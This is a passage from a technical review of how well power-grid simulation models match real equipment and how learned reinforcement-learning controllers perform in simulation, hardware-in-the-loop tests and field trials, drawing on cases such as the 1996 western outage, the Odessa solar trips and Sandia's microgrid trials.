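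The second change added automatic generation control, the supervisory program that adjusts power stations to restore frequency and planned exchanges. Planners typically leave it out of dynamic simulations, presumably because it is slow. After the McNary generators tripped, the program raised output at three dams, mostly in the upper Columbia region, which put more power on lines that were already under stress. After this response, damping fell from about zero to −2.66%. A designer who assumes that the slow and fast layers of control don't affect each other would have missed the drop in damping.

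Next, the modelers removed the speed controls of large steam turbines from the model, because many steam plants take minutes to raise their output. The simulated frequency then matched the recording closely. They also added the voltage controls of hydro plants on the lower Columbia, the limits on several generators, and an operator's intervention at one power station.

The simulation still had more damping than the real grid, so as a fifth change they altered the loads. They replaced simple loads in the north-west and Canada with a mixture that included electric motors, since it was a hot Saturday with heavy use of air conditioning and irrigation pumps. The final model agreed well with the recording:

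| Stage of the outage | Recorded swing | Simulated swing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillation | 0.266 Hz, 0% damping | 0.247 Hz, 0% damping |
| After automatic generation control responded | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

The first four changes are well supported because they represent equipment and actions the engineers knew about. The load change is less well supported. It is plausible for a hot day, but the engineers estimated the mix of loads and made the change after seeing that the simulation was still too stable.

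The Powertech engineers reproduced the outage with different changes, using loads that draw constant power, with no motors, and a simpler model of the direct-current line. They argued that loads and generator excitation controls mattered most, and that adjusting the stabilisers at just three plants in southern California would have prevented the growing swings. Kosterev and colleagues replied that a simulation can produce growing swings in several ways, and that a model that fits one condition well may not fit others. They also objected that some of Powertech's changes had no physical basis. Their own studies suggested other remedies, such as more capacitors to support the voltage.

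Both models fitted the same outage but led to different advice, so matching one recording isn't enough to show which model is right. Kosterev and colleagues have the stronger case on the direct-current line because they modelled its actual controls. Neither side had measurements that could show whose model of the loads was right.

Some of this was avoidable. John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote in the same discussion that a regional working group had reported almost all of these modelling faults years earlier. Kosterev and colleagues answered that the region had approved the group's recommendations but not carried them out. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the outage led to mandatory performance tests for western power plants, with updates every five years. Loads remained difficult to model. Kosterev wrote in *System Model Validation* (2013)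 that engineers could tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but that the models predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

### The solar disturbances near Odessa, Texas

Inverters have since added a harder problem, because much of their behaviour depends on software that the grid operator can't see. On 9 May 2021 a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa and caused a short circuit. A breaker cleared it within three cycles, or 50 milliseconds, and the voltage recovered almost at once, but solar plants up to 200 miles away cut their output by a total of 1,112 MW. Each plant's own protection or controls reduced its output, and none was disconnected by the fault itself.

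NERC and its Texas regional body examined the models of the affected plants. The grid operator, ERCOT, had standard phasor models for 16 of the 18 solar plants and EMT models for 15 of them. The phasor models did not show the tripping, as expected given their limits. The EMT models should have done better, but ERCOT's routine high-voltage and phase-jump tests had not revealed the tripping in either kind of model. The models apparently lacked the protection functions that tripped the real inverters, including some that the manufacturer had hard-coded.

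NERC distinguishes between a model's fidelity (whether it includes the functions of the real equipment) and its quality (whether its settings match those in the field). The Odessa models lacked fidelity, and more accurate settings can't make up for a missing function. Many of the EMT models also dated from before ERCOT introduced detailed checks, and the new requirements didn't apply to existing plants.

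The investigation found a coupling that ERCOT had not known about. One manufacturer's inverters stop supplying current during a fault but leave their output capacitors connected to the grid, where they feed in a fixed amount of reactive power. Most plants that tripped waited the default five minutes to restart, but some returned after about 30 seconds because their owners had changed the timer. ERCOT had no rule for restart times, so anyone simulating the recovery would have had to guess them.

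In June 2022 another fault near Odessa caused solar plants to lose about 1,700 MW of output, and the plants' models again failed to reproduce the tripping. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) reports more than 15,000 MW of unexpected losses in major events since 2016, in Texas and elsewhere. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them afterwards in its own studies.

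### How well models match the equipment in the field

In 2024 NERC asked the owners of solar, wind and battery plants for their actual settings and for the models they had submitted. NERC (2025) checked the data for 150 plants, with these results:

| Setting | Field setting matches the owner's model file | Field setting matches the model of the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency at all | 87% | 87% |
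| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Frequency below which it responds | 42% | 35% |
| Frequency above which it responds | 40% | 33% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through begins | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through begins | 52% | 37% |

The models are usually correct about whether a plant responds to frequency, but not about how strongly it responds. Stability calculations need the strength of the response because it sets the loop gain.

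Some of these mismatches may be data-entry errors. Owners typed in the field settings by hand, many with help from manufacturers or consultants. When they also typed in the values from their own model, the droop settings they entered matched the model file only 69% of the time, so the real models may be somewhat better than the table suggests. But several owners told NERC that even basic settings were difficult to obtain, and owners who can't readily say how their plants are set can't keep a model up to date.

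About two-thirds of the protection settings would also disconnect inverters under conditions the equipment could withstand, so a model based on the equipment's ratings would overestimate how many plants stay connected. According to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date*, only 7% of owners followed federal guidance to submit both a standard model and a manufacturer's own model.

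ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (April 2026) summarises a review of four disturbances in western North America in 2024. Inverters again tripped or reduced output during faults that cleared normally, mostly because of their settings rather than defective equipment. One cause was a firmware reset, which can suddenly make a model wrong even if engineers have just validated it.

New standards may improve this. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has called for standards on validating inverter models and including them in models of the whole grid (Federal Register, 2026). NERC submitted a set in November 2025, and the commission was still reviewing it in February 2026, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026). The need is growing, since wind, solar and battery projects make up 83% of the queue to connect to the grid in part of the central United States, according to *Risk 5 Inadequate Inverter Performance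 and Modeling* from MRO, the NERC regional body there.

### What follows for a policy trained on these models

A policy trained in a simulator where solar plants always survive a fault will learn to rely on them. If it schedules batteries, it may keep little energy in reserve, because reserves cost money and were never used in training. A fault like the one in May 2021 could then remove more than 1,000 MW of generation while the batteries are nearly empty. A human planner using the same model would also rely too much on the solar plants, but might keep some reserve out of habit. Training gives the policy no incentive to keep any unless its reward or limits require it.

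Judging by NERC's figures, trainers who vary plant settings at random should use a wide range. If the simulator lacks some protection functions, trainers can crudely compensate by disconnecting a random share of the solar plants after every simulated fault, without modelling the cause. The policy would then learn to keep a reserve, which would make normal operation somewhat less efficient. It would still not learn how the voltage behaves while the plants trip and return, because the simulator would not calculate that correctly.

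When several models reproduce the same event, as in the argument over the 1996 outage, trainers can also test the policy on all of them. A policy might rely on generator stabilisers if trained only on Powertech's model, or on voltage support if trained only on Bonneville's. If it works in one model and oscillates in the other, the engineers know which measurements they need before they can trust it. Testing on events that nobody used to tune the models would be better still, but major disturbances are rare.

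Even a model that reproduces every past event has been checked only against a grid without the new controller. A fast controller may respond to small voltage changes that had no effect on the old equipment, and so produce oscillations unlike any in earlier recordings. Engineers would need recordings made with the controller connected to the grid to check the model's predictions of how the two affect each other.

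## Simulation experiments with learned controllers

Researchers mostly test learned policies in simulators. They can train a policy on one model and test it on another to see how it performs when the model it was trained on is wrong.

### Training on a wrong model

In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested learned voltage controllers in simulation. The researchers are from New Mexico State University and ISO New England, which operates the grid in six north-eastern US states. Their policies had to bring voltages back into the range from 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, for example by changing generators' voltage setpoints. After each action, a power-flow program calculated the new voltages, and the policy tried again if any was still out of range. An episode's score was the average reward per attempt,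 so a policy did best by correcting everything at the first attempt.

The researchers first put errors into the training models' line impedances, which determine how far a given flow of power shifts the voltage. Of the four training models, one was exact, two had an error on a single line (8% in one and 20% in the other), and one had random errors of up to ±20% on every line. Each policy trained for 10,000 episodes and then faced 5,000 test episodes on the correct model. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds, on a standard 14-node grid and on a synthetic 200-node grid of Illinois. Policies trained on the wrong models corrected the voltages almost as well as those trained on the exact one, and did so within a single step. When the reward also counted power losses, the model errors affected the losses but not the voltage control.

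The width of the permitted range may explain much of this. Suppose a voltage is at 1.07 and the policy's target is 1.00. If the real grid responds 20% less than the model predicts, the voltage ends at 1.014, and if it responds 20% more, at 0.986. Both values are well within the permitted range.

A line outage changes the grid more drastically than an impedance error. On the Illinois grid, Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested a policy with random outages among the ten most heavily loaded lines. They then took ISO New England's own model and reduced it from about 21,000 nodes to about 1,200 by merging nodes joined only by breakers. On this reduced model, they trained a policy on 20 outages of one or two components and tested it on ten others not used in training. The policy corrected every violation in one step in 5,000 test cases.

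The experiments by Shi, Zhang and colleagues support their conclusion that learned policies can control voltage reliably despite errors in the grid model, for the errors they tested. They don't prove, as the researchers also conclude, that the policies are suitable for managing real grids. The 5,000 New England cases contain only ten new outages, which the researchers chose for variety and difficulty. The reduced model has about 3,400 branches, and therefore about 5.8 million possible pairs of outages. Even if the ten had been a random sample, a policy that fails after one outage in four would have had a 6% chance of passing all of them. In some of the earlier New England cases, the outage itself cleared the violation before the policy acted. The researchers tried the impedance errors only on the two smaller grids.

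The simulator is a more serious limitation. A power-flow program calculates the steady state after each action, so every correction takes full effect before the next measurement. The simulated measurements and commands arrive without delay, and no other learning controller responds. A policy that would oscillate against a second controller could therefore get the same score as one that wouldn't. The tests with impedance errors also don't show how a policy performs when a connection is missing from its model.

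Another of their experiments shows that a controller can score well on voltage while adjusting equipment unnecessarily. The policy controlled 17 transformers with adjustable taps, which change the voltage in steps. Without a reward for leaving equipment alone, it changed the taps on all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. With such a reward, it changed fewer and still controlled the voltage. Unnecessary tap changes wear out equipment, and on a shared network they also give other controllers more changes to respond to.

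### Voltage violations during and after training

Other simulations have been less favourable, even with a correct model. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, trained policies to control capacitors and batteries on a 13-node network, again with a range of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. They compared two common RL methods, PPO and SAC, with three versions of SAC that pay more attention to the voltage limits. After training, they ran each policy for 50 episodes of 24 steps:

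| Policy | Voltage readings out of range (%) | Largest deviation from nominal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82 | 7.5 |
| SAC | 0.49 | 5.8 |
| SAC with an adaptive penalty for violations | 0.41 | 6.1 |
| SAC with rule-based corrections during training | 0.36 | 5.7 |
| SAC with an adaptive penalty and simulated operator guidance | 0 | 4.9 |

The adaptive penalty grows during training as long as violations persist. It made violations slightly rarer than under plain SAC, but the worst one was larger. A policy can lower a penalty on total violations by avoiding several small violations while allowing one large one. During training, plain SAC and the version with only the penalty earned the highest rewards of the policies compared, but still occasionally broke the voltage limits.

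The best policy learned from what Akter and Nazaripouya call human guidance, although the guidance came from a program. The program runs each proposed action through the simulator, and if a voltage would leave its range, it looks for a better action and applies that instead. This is a shield with a perfect model, active only during training. The final policy broke no limit in 50 test episodes without the program, so it had learned something lasting from the corrections. The evidence is still thin, because a policy that broke a limit in one episode in twenty would have about an 8% chance of completing 50 episodes without a violation. The comparison may also be unfair to the other policies, because the test drew actions at random from each policy's range of likely actions, whereas an operator would probably switch the randomness off.

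### Keeping a transmission grid running

Research on larger grids often uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. Malik used it to test the shield described earlier. A policy can adjust the output of power stations, or it can change which lines and generators connect to each other at a substation, a method called topology control. Topology control costs almost nothing, but a single substation in the larger test grids can have more than 65,000 configurations.

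*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned Grid2Op into a standard set of tasks with the help of grid operators. Each policy has to keep the grid running for a simulated month in five-minute steps. The run ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated. The table shows the average share of the month that PPO survived when choosing from 50 switching actions, the easiest setting. Under the "idle" rule, the policy acts only when a line is above 95% of its capacity. The "restore" rule also returns the switches to their original positions once the danger has passed.

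| Grid | PPO alone (%) | With idle rule (%) | With restore rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 74 | 99 | 97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 6 | 17 | 29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7 | 13 | 18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 4 | 18 | 28 |

Two other RL methods did no better than 29% on any of the larger grids. When policies adjusted power stations instead of switches, none kept any grid running for more than 25% of the month. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues limited training to 48 hours of computing, and the versions with extra rules completed fewer training steps in that time, so some of these policies might have improved with more training. Two simple rules based on operators' habits still improved PPO on every grid.

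On the 14-substation grid, policies trained with safety limits on overloads had more severe overloads than policies trained without them, and kept the grid running for less time. The researchers suspect that the limits made the task so hard that the policies learned little. In Akter and Nazaripouya's simpler voltage task, a similar penalty helped a little. A designer therefore can't assume that a policy is safer because its training included a safety constraint.

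These results suggest that Malik's test on the larger grid was probably too short to separate good policies from bad ones. Every version of the policy survived the full 200 steps, but 200 five-minute steps are only about 2.5% of a month. On RL2Grid's 36-substation version, which also has 59 lines and 37 loads, PPO alone lasted 6% of the month on average, and that still counts as a failure.

Specialised policies score much higher. Many of them come from *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions based on Grid2Op. In September 2026, *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* reported a policy that survived 99.3% of all steps and 96.7% of test episodes kept out of training, so about one episode in thirty still ended in collapse. The study compared ways of describing a grid to a neural network. For one of the weaker descriptions, adding figures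 for how the loss of each line changes the flow on every other line raised survival from 86.7% to 92.4% of episodes. Adding other electrical sensitivities to the best description brought no gain.

Published results do not establish that researchers have solved the RL2Grid tasks since 2025. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues point out that competition entries use their own inputs and very short lists of actions, which makes scores hard to compare. Many entries also rely on more than learning. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) compares its method on the 118-substation grid with an adaptation of a 2023 winner, which combines earlier approaches with hand-written safety rules for that grid.

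According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), the leading entries have moved from plain RL towards staged training and tree search, in which a program tries out sequences of actions in a model before choosing one. If that model is the same simulator that later scores the policy, the program has the same unrealistic advantage as Malik's shield. The study's own test uses 1,004 recorded scenarios of supply and demand on the 14-substation grid, with 10% kept out of training. This shows whether a policy can handle new weather and demand, but the grid and the simulator's equations stay the same.

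### Searching for the worst case

An average over random episodes can hide a specific weakness. The opponent in RL2Grid disconnects randomly chosen lines without warning. Suppose a policy can handle 56 of the 59 line outages on a grid. Each random outage has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, while testing all 59 is certain to reveal it for the operating condition tested. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues recommend that future simulators test the loss of each component, or use an adversary designed to defeat the policy being tested.

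An adversary can also tamper with the measurements. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, 2025) warns that small changes to a neural network's inputs can easily lead a policy to an unsafe action. Ordinary noise tests can miss this danger, as a simple linear policy shows. Suppose the policy sets a battery's output, as a fraction of its rating, to a weighted sum of 100 sensor readings, with weights of 0.2 or −0.2, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.01. Random errors mostly cancel and typically change the output by about 1% of the battery's rating. An adversary who makes every error 0.01 in size, and chooses the signs so that all the errors push the output the same way, can change it by 100 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 20% of the rating.

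Even without an attacker, another controller's actions shift many voltages at once in a regular pattern, whereas sensor noise affects each reading separately. The pattern will rarely be the worst possible one for the policy, but it may still have a much larger effect than random noise of the same size, which engineers usually add in training.

Verification can find harmful inputs with certainty, but Marzari and colleagues consider it too slow to run throughout training. They instead record the states in which the policy acted unsafely and start some later training episodes from those states. They tried this with two RL methods on a six-substation grid, in 50 runs per method. The policies earned higher rewards and pushed lines past 95% of capacity less often than policies trained in the usual way. Starting episodes in bad states should also help with restarts after an outage, but the method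 can collect only states the simulator can produce.

### Several policies on one grid

The inverters that Cui and colleagues trained side by side had much the same goal, and each mainly affected the voltage nearby. Voltage control with many such devices has become a common test for multi-agent RL, in which several policies learn together. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025) describes a 2021 benchmark in which the agents are rooftop solar inverters and other reactive-power devices. A transmission grid is a harder case because switching one line can redirect power hundreds of kilometres away.

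*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divided Grid2Op's grids into regions, each with its own policy, and all the policies shared one reward. In the decentralised setting, each policy received measurements only from its own region and the lines connecting it to its neighbours. For comparison, the researchers also trained a single PPO policy on measurements from the whole grid. The table shows the average share of an episode that each approach survived over two years of test data. MAPPO is the multi-agent version of PPO.

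| Controller | Switching, 14 substations (% of four weeks) | Adjusting generation and batteries, 118 substations (% of one week) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 18 | 29 |
| Several policies (MAPPO) | 79 | 58 |
| Single policy (PPO) | 38 | 67 |
| Several policies, another method (QPLEX or MASAC) | 4 | 25 |

Dividing control of the small grid among several policies improved switching. A single policy was better at adjusting generation on the large grid, though it needed about three times as much training. In each task, one of the multi-agent methods did worse than taking no action.

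MAPPO failed when it had to control switches on the 118-substation grid. Actions that relieved lines in one region often overloaded distant lines, and Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues found that this problem doesn't occur on the 14-substation grid. Anyone who tested only the small grid would have seen four weeks of fairly good operation and no sign of the problem. The researchers also name other causes, including the huge number of possible actions and the difficulty of tracing a delayed overload back to the policy that caused it.

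In RL2Grid, the idle rule raised a single PPO policy's survival on the 14-substation grid from 74% to 99%. With several MAPPO policies on a grid of the same size, survival during training was about 84% without the rule and about 20% with it. The researchers think the rule left the policies too few opportunities to practise coordinated switching. If they are right, adding the rule after training might do less harm. Still, a utility shouldn't assume that a rule that helps one learning controller will help several.

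Like the earlier experiments, these leave out fast transients, inverter behaviour and protection systems. The policies also share a reward, so none can raise its own by lowering another's.

### RAND's game between grid companies

Companies on a real grid have partly conflicting goals. RAND, a US policy research organisation, tried to model this as a game in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025). Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, companies that manage demand for groups of customers, decide how much to consume. Each has its own payoff, and all receive a penalty if total supply and demand don't match.

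At each step, the simulation selects one player at random to make a new decision. The probability that the player chooses action a is proportional to

exp(T · u(a))

where u(a) is the payoff from that action. With a large T, the player almost always chooses the best action. With a smaller T, it sometimes chooses a worse one. Some players also lose their communications link at random and have to repeat their previous decision.

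Tapia and colleagues gave some players one of four advantages that AI might bring:

- They can consider every possible action, while other players consider only actions close to their current one.
- They get to make decisions more often.
- They lose communications half as often.
- They have a higher T, so they choose the best action more reliably.

The main tests gave each advantage to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 generators and the same number of aggregators. For each advantage and level of adoption, they ran the game 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time. They measured total welfare, which is roughly the sum of the payoffs minus the penalty for mismatch.

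Rising adoption caused problems only when the AI players had a wide choice of actions. With three AI players of each type, welfare quickly reached nearly its highest value and stayed there. With six or more, some runs fell to a much worse equilibrium, and this happened more often as adoption rose. A player with a wide choice occasionally picked a bad action far from its current one, and the next players often couldn't compensate. Players with a narrow choice also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others to correct.

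The formula helps explain why having many options is risky here. Suppose T = 1, the best action has a payoff of 0, and every alternative has a payoff of −7. A player with five alternatives chooses one of them about 0.5% of the time. With 100 alternatives, this rises to about 8%, even though the payoff of each alternative is unchanged.

Tapia and colleagues then limited the AI players to actions close to their current ones, without removing their other advantages. This stopped the drift, but welfare settled at about −970,000, which is better than the −4.5 million of the bad equilibrium but far below the roughly −16,000 that the game reached with three unrestricted AI players of each type. The researchers suggest that a looser limit might do better. They recommend restricting what AI can do in the grid, keeping human oversight, or using AI where its mistakes would have little effect.

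These results may have little to do with AI. An AI player differs from the others only in one parameter or in its list of actions, and no player learns anything. Players also fell into the bad equilibrium when the researchers rebuilt the original 2020 game, in which every player can consider every action and none counts as AI. The cause therefore seems to be a wide choice of actions combined with occasional random mistakes, whoever makes them. Real learned policies sometimes make large errors in unfamiliar conditions, but nothing suggests that they do so at the rate this formula gives. The main tests also varied one advantage at a time, so they don't show what would happen if players had a wide choice and rarely made mistakes.

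The rebuilt game also did not fully reproduce the original results. It had a second, better equilibrium that the 2020 paper had not reported, and Tapia and colleagues could not tell whether this came from different starting conditions, parameters or code. The game contains no voltages, line overloads or cascading failures. Because only one player moves at a time, it also can't produce the oscillation of the two inverters at a shared node. The researchers describe the findings as suggestions for further work.

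The working paper is a better guide to the researchers' findings than a RAND article for general readers, which presents the result more strongly. The article describes simulations of "a working power grid" in which operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. In the working paper's game, players do not try to understand each other, and those without AI were the ones that steadied the system.

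### Chargers that follow the same price

The same article describes a more favourable simulation, in which researchers at RAND and RAND Europe modelled a very cold week in Europe. AI programs shifted household demand to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until the evening. The programs hardly affected prices, but they increased the energy in reserve and prevented sharp swings in demand.

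Learned controllers can create a peak in demand if many devices follow the same price and the price responds to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 electric cars each need two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts every night. A company trains a charging policy in a simulator of a single house, using recorded prices, and the policy learns to charge in the two cheapest hours. The simulator assumes that charging doesn't affect the price, which is accurate for one car. Once all 10,000 owners install the policy, the chargers draw 70 megawatts in the same two hours. If the charging were spread evenly over an eight-hour night, they would draw 17.5 megawatts.

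If the supplier responds to the high demand by raising the price of those hours the next night, the chargers all move to another two hours, and so does the peak. If there were only two charging periods and each night's price depended on the previous night's demand, all 70 MW would switch between them every night. This is the same problem as with the two inverters, except that the chargers respond to price instead of voltage, and over a day instead of a second.

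The remedy is similar too. If only 1,000 of the cars may change their charging period on any one night, the load in the two periods goes from 70 and 0 MW to 63 and 7 MW, and is evenly split after five nights. The company can't find out that this limit is needed by testing in the single-house simulator, because the policy works perfectly there. It would have to simulate thousands of chargers together, with a price that responds to their total demand.

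### How much a passed test can prove

When MAPPO's local actions overloaded distant lines in simulation, the researchers found a problem that engineers can look for on a real grid. They still have to check that the simulator didn't cause the failure. In a co-simulation, for example, a long interval between data exchanges can cause one.

A simulation in which nothing fails is harder to interpret. If a policy passes n independent random tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 passes suggest a rate below one in 1,000. This bound applies only to the conditions that the simulator can generate. If the simulator keeps the neighbouring inverter's output constant, even 3 million passes won't reveal that the two inverters oscillate at a shared node. To find such a fault, engineers have to add the missing interaction to the simulation or test the controllers on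 equipment where it occurs.

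## Hardware tests and field trials of AI controllers

Mistakes on a live network can harm customers, so engineers usually begin hardware tests by connecting the real equipment to a simulated network.

### Real equipment on a simulated grid

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing connects a real device to a real-time simulation of everything around it. If the device is a controller, the simulator sends it measurements and carries out its commands on simulated equipment, so only signals pass between them. In power HIL, the device is an inverter, a battery or other power equipment, and real current flows. The simulator must calculate each millisecond of grid behaviour within a millisecond, which limits the size and detail of the simulated network.

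In *Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments of a Microgrid With a Grid-Forming Battery Inverter*, Pratt, Prabakar and Symko-Davies (2025) used both methods for a microgrid at Borrego Springs, a California desert community at the end of a single transmission line. The utility wanted a battery inverter, instead of diesel generators, to set the microgrid's voltage and frequency when it was disconnected from the main grid. The microgrid controller did not use machine learning, but an AI controller could go through the same test.

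| Part of the microgrid | In the test |
|---|---|
| Microgrid controller | Real, the same as in the field |
| Controllers for transformer taps and a capacitor bank | Real |
| Main battery inverter, 1 MW | Real, but an 88-kilowatt unit from the same product line |
| Relay that operates the switch to the main grid | Real |
| The switch, three distribution lines and rooftop solar panels | Simulated |
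| Smaller battery, ultracapacitor and diesel generators | Simulated |
| Transmission grid | Simulated in simple form |

The power HIL part of such a test repeats these steps:

1. The simulator calculates the grid voltage where the inverter connects.
2. An amplifier produces this voltage at full power.
3. The inverter responds by changing its current.
4. Sensors measure the response, and the simulator scales it up and uses it in the next step.

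At Borrego Springs, each simulation step took 95 microseconds and the scale factor was 11.36. The main benefit of power hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing is that it includes the real inverter's firmware. The models of the solar plants near Odessa lacked protection functions that tripped the real inverters, and a power HIL test with a similar fault could have revealed those functions. However, scaling treats a 1 MW installation as about eleven small inverters that respond in unison, so the test can't show whether they would disturb each other.

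The interface also introduces errors. When the inverter ran at between 25% and 54% of its rating, its power in the simulation was within 3% of the real value. When it ran at 8%, the simulation showed a third less power than the inverter supplied. A controller tested with its battery nearly idle would therefore get a misleading response from the simulated grid.

When the microgrid separated from the main grid in one test, its frequency fell to 59.89 Hz and settled at 59.98 Hz. The simulated ultracapacitor should have discharged to help, but the real inverter corrected most of the drop in 75 milliseconds, before the ultracapacitor model could react. Pratt and colleagues think the controls in their model were too slow. The test leaves open what the real ultracapacitor would do, because HIL testing closes the sim-to-real gap only for components that are physically present.

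A test can also include several controllers at once. The platform in *Voltage Regulation Performance Evaluation of Distributed Energy Resource Management* connects two real grid-management programs and physical power equipment to a model of a utility's network. This setup can show whether programs that each work alone interfere with each other when run together.

### Instability from the test interface

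The amplifier, the sensors and the simulator's time step all add delay. A delay of 95 microseconds shifts a 60 Hz wave by about 2°, which hardly matters in a test of slow voltage control. It shifts a 1,000 Hz oscillation by 34°, enough to affect a test of an inverter's fastest controls.

Delay can even make the test unstable when the real system would be stable. Suppose the simulated grid is a fixed voltage E behind a resistance Rₛ, and the real device behaves like a resistance Rₕ. If a wire connected the two, the voltage would settle at once. In power HIL, the simulator has to calculate each voltage v from the current it measured one step earlier:

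v(next) = E − Rₛ · v/Rₕ

Each step multiplies any error by −Rₛ/Rₕ, so the error shrinks by half per step if Rₛ is half of Rₕ and grows by half if Rₛ is 1.5 times Rₕ. In the second case, with steps of 95 microseconds, an error of 0.1 volts passes 100 volts in less than 2 milliseconds unless protection shuts the amplifier down.

A weak grid has a large Rₛ, so the interface is least dependable for weak grids, where inverters are also most likely to have stability problems. An engineer who finds an oscillation in such a test has to work out whether the inverter or the interface caused it.

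Filtering the returned measurement stabilizes the interface. If the simulator moves only halfway to the newly measured current at each step, the multiplier in the unstable example becomes −0.25, and the error dies out. But the filter also weakens fast oscillations that the real system would have, so the test may hide the fault the engineers are looking for. They can repeat the test with another filter or time step. An oscillation caused by the interface should then change frequency or disappear, while one caused by the inverter should stay much the same.

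### Sandia's tests in New Mexico and Texas

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the US have tested an AI controller in simulation, then in power hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) experiments, and then in field trials. The lab's press release *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes the work.

The controller is part of a distributed energy resource management system (DERMS), a program that coordinates equipment such as solar inverters and batteries. It forecasts demand and available power, then sends setpoints to many devices to keep the voltage steady. Utilities usually control voltage with capacitor banks and mechanical regulators. Inverters already on the network can respond more smoothly, and using them could save a utility some upgrades. The program acts automatically in a closed loop, but the inverters presumably keep their own fast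 controls.

After simulating the controller, the team connected it to commercial inverters and other devices at Sandia's laboratory in Albuquerque. The controller had to update its setpoints as a real-time simulator rapidly changed grid conditions. Sandia engineer Rachid Darbali-Zamora says simulations don't really capture communication problems. With real equipment, the team could check whether the controller still performed well when messages arrived late or data links slowed down.

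The release doesn't give the length of the delays or their effect on the voltage, although these are probably the most useful results of the laboratory tests. The delay that a controller can tolerate depends on how strongly it corrects errors, so a utility can't judge from a general statement whether its network is fast enough. Late messages can do more harm than lost ones. For example, if the controller tells an inverter to absorb reactive power because the voltage is high, but the command arrives 20 seconds later, when a cloud has already lowered the voltage, the inverter lowers it further. If the command had been lost, the inverter would have kept its old setting. A simulator can include such delays only after someone has measured them.

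The team then took the controller to two sites in Lubbock, Texas. The first was SWiFT, Sandia's wind-power test site, where the engineers connected the controller to operating equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *Microgrids, Infrastructure, and Advanced Controls Launchpad* lists three 200-kilowatt turbines there. The second was a microgrid at Texas Tech University that includes a data centre, a large battery, a diesel generator, solar panels and adjustable loads.

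To measure the controller's effect, the team ran it for one whole day and left it off for another. Voltage at the site is typically about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Darbali-Zamora says the improvement is visible in the two days' voltage graphs. The release includes neither the graphs nor a figure for the improvement.

### What a two-day comparison can show

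Two days can differ for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as weather, demand and the voltage on the lines that supply the site. In a hypothetical case where these factors give the daily average voltage a standard deviation of half a percentage point, two days without any controller would differ by at least one percentage point about one time in six. Recording the voltage every second doesn't help, because all the readings from one day share the same weather. If the test instead alternated ten days with the controller and ten without, the two averages would almost never differ that much by chance.

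A bigger effect takes fewer days to detect. If the controller removed most of a persistent 5% voltage excess, a single day might well be enough to show that it can lower the voltage. But a much simpler controller, such as an inverter set to absorb a constant amount of reactive power, would also reduce a constant excess. To show what the AI contributes, the team would have to compare it with a conventional control rule on the same equipment.

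The trial provides even less evidence about rare failures. If a harmful interaction with other equipment occurs once a month on average, a one-day trial has about a 97% chance of missing it. The demonstrations support the claim that the controller can run on real equipment for a day and probably improves the voltage. That is narrower than the conclusion of Sandia researcher Miguel Jimenez-Aparicio, who says they "prove that AI can meaningfully improve how microgrids and distributed resources operate".

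The technical papers behind the release may contain better evidence, but the release doesn't name them or the algorithm. They are probably the ones listed in Sandia National Laboratories' *Wind Hybrid Integration Platform (WHIP)*, because that project also developed an AI-driven DERMS under Darbali-Zamora. Several of these papers use RL. *Reactive Power Control for Fast-Acting Voltage Regulation of Distributed Wind Turbines* (Jimenez-Aparicio and Darbali-Zamora, 2023) applies it to the reactive power of wind turbines. Another paper trains several policies to jointly regulate voltage, and a third uses RL to steady the frequency of an isolated microgrid.

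According to the project page, the RL controller for wind turbines holds voltage more precisely than the usual volt-var curve, a fixed rule that sets reactive power based on voltage. The field trial lacks this comparison. However, the only paper on the page with power HIL in its title tests a volt-var curve, so it is unclear which of the RL methods, if any, ran on the hardware in Albuquerque or Lubbock.

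### Measuring the gap with a video game

Sandia's release doesn't compare the controller's performance in simulation with its performance on hardware, so it doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built to measure such a gap. It plays the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, so a bad policy can't hurt anyone. One computer runs the game. A second runs the policy, receives images of the screen from a camera and sends key presses through an electronic keyboard emulator. The parts cost less than 400 dollars, not counting the computers.

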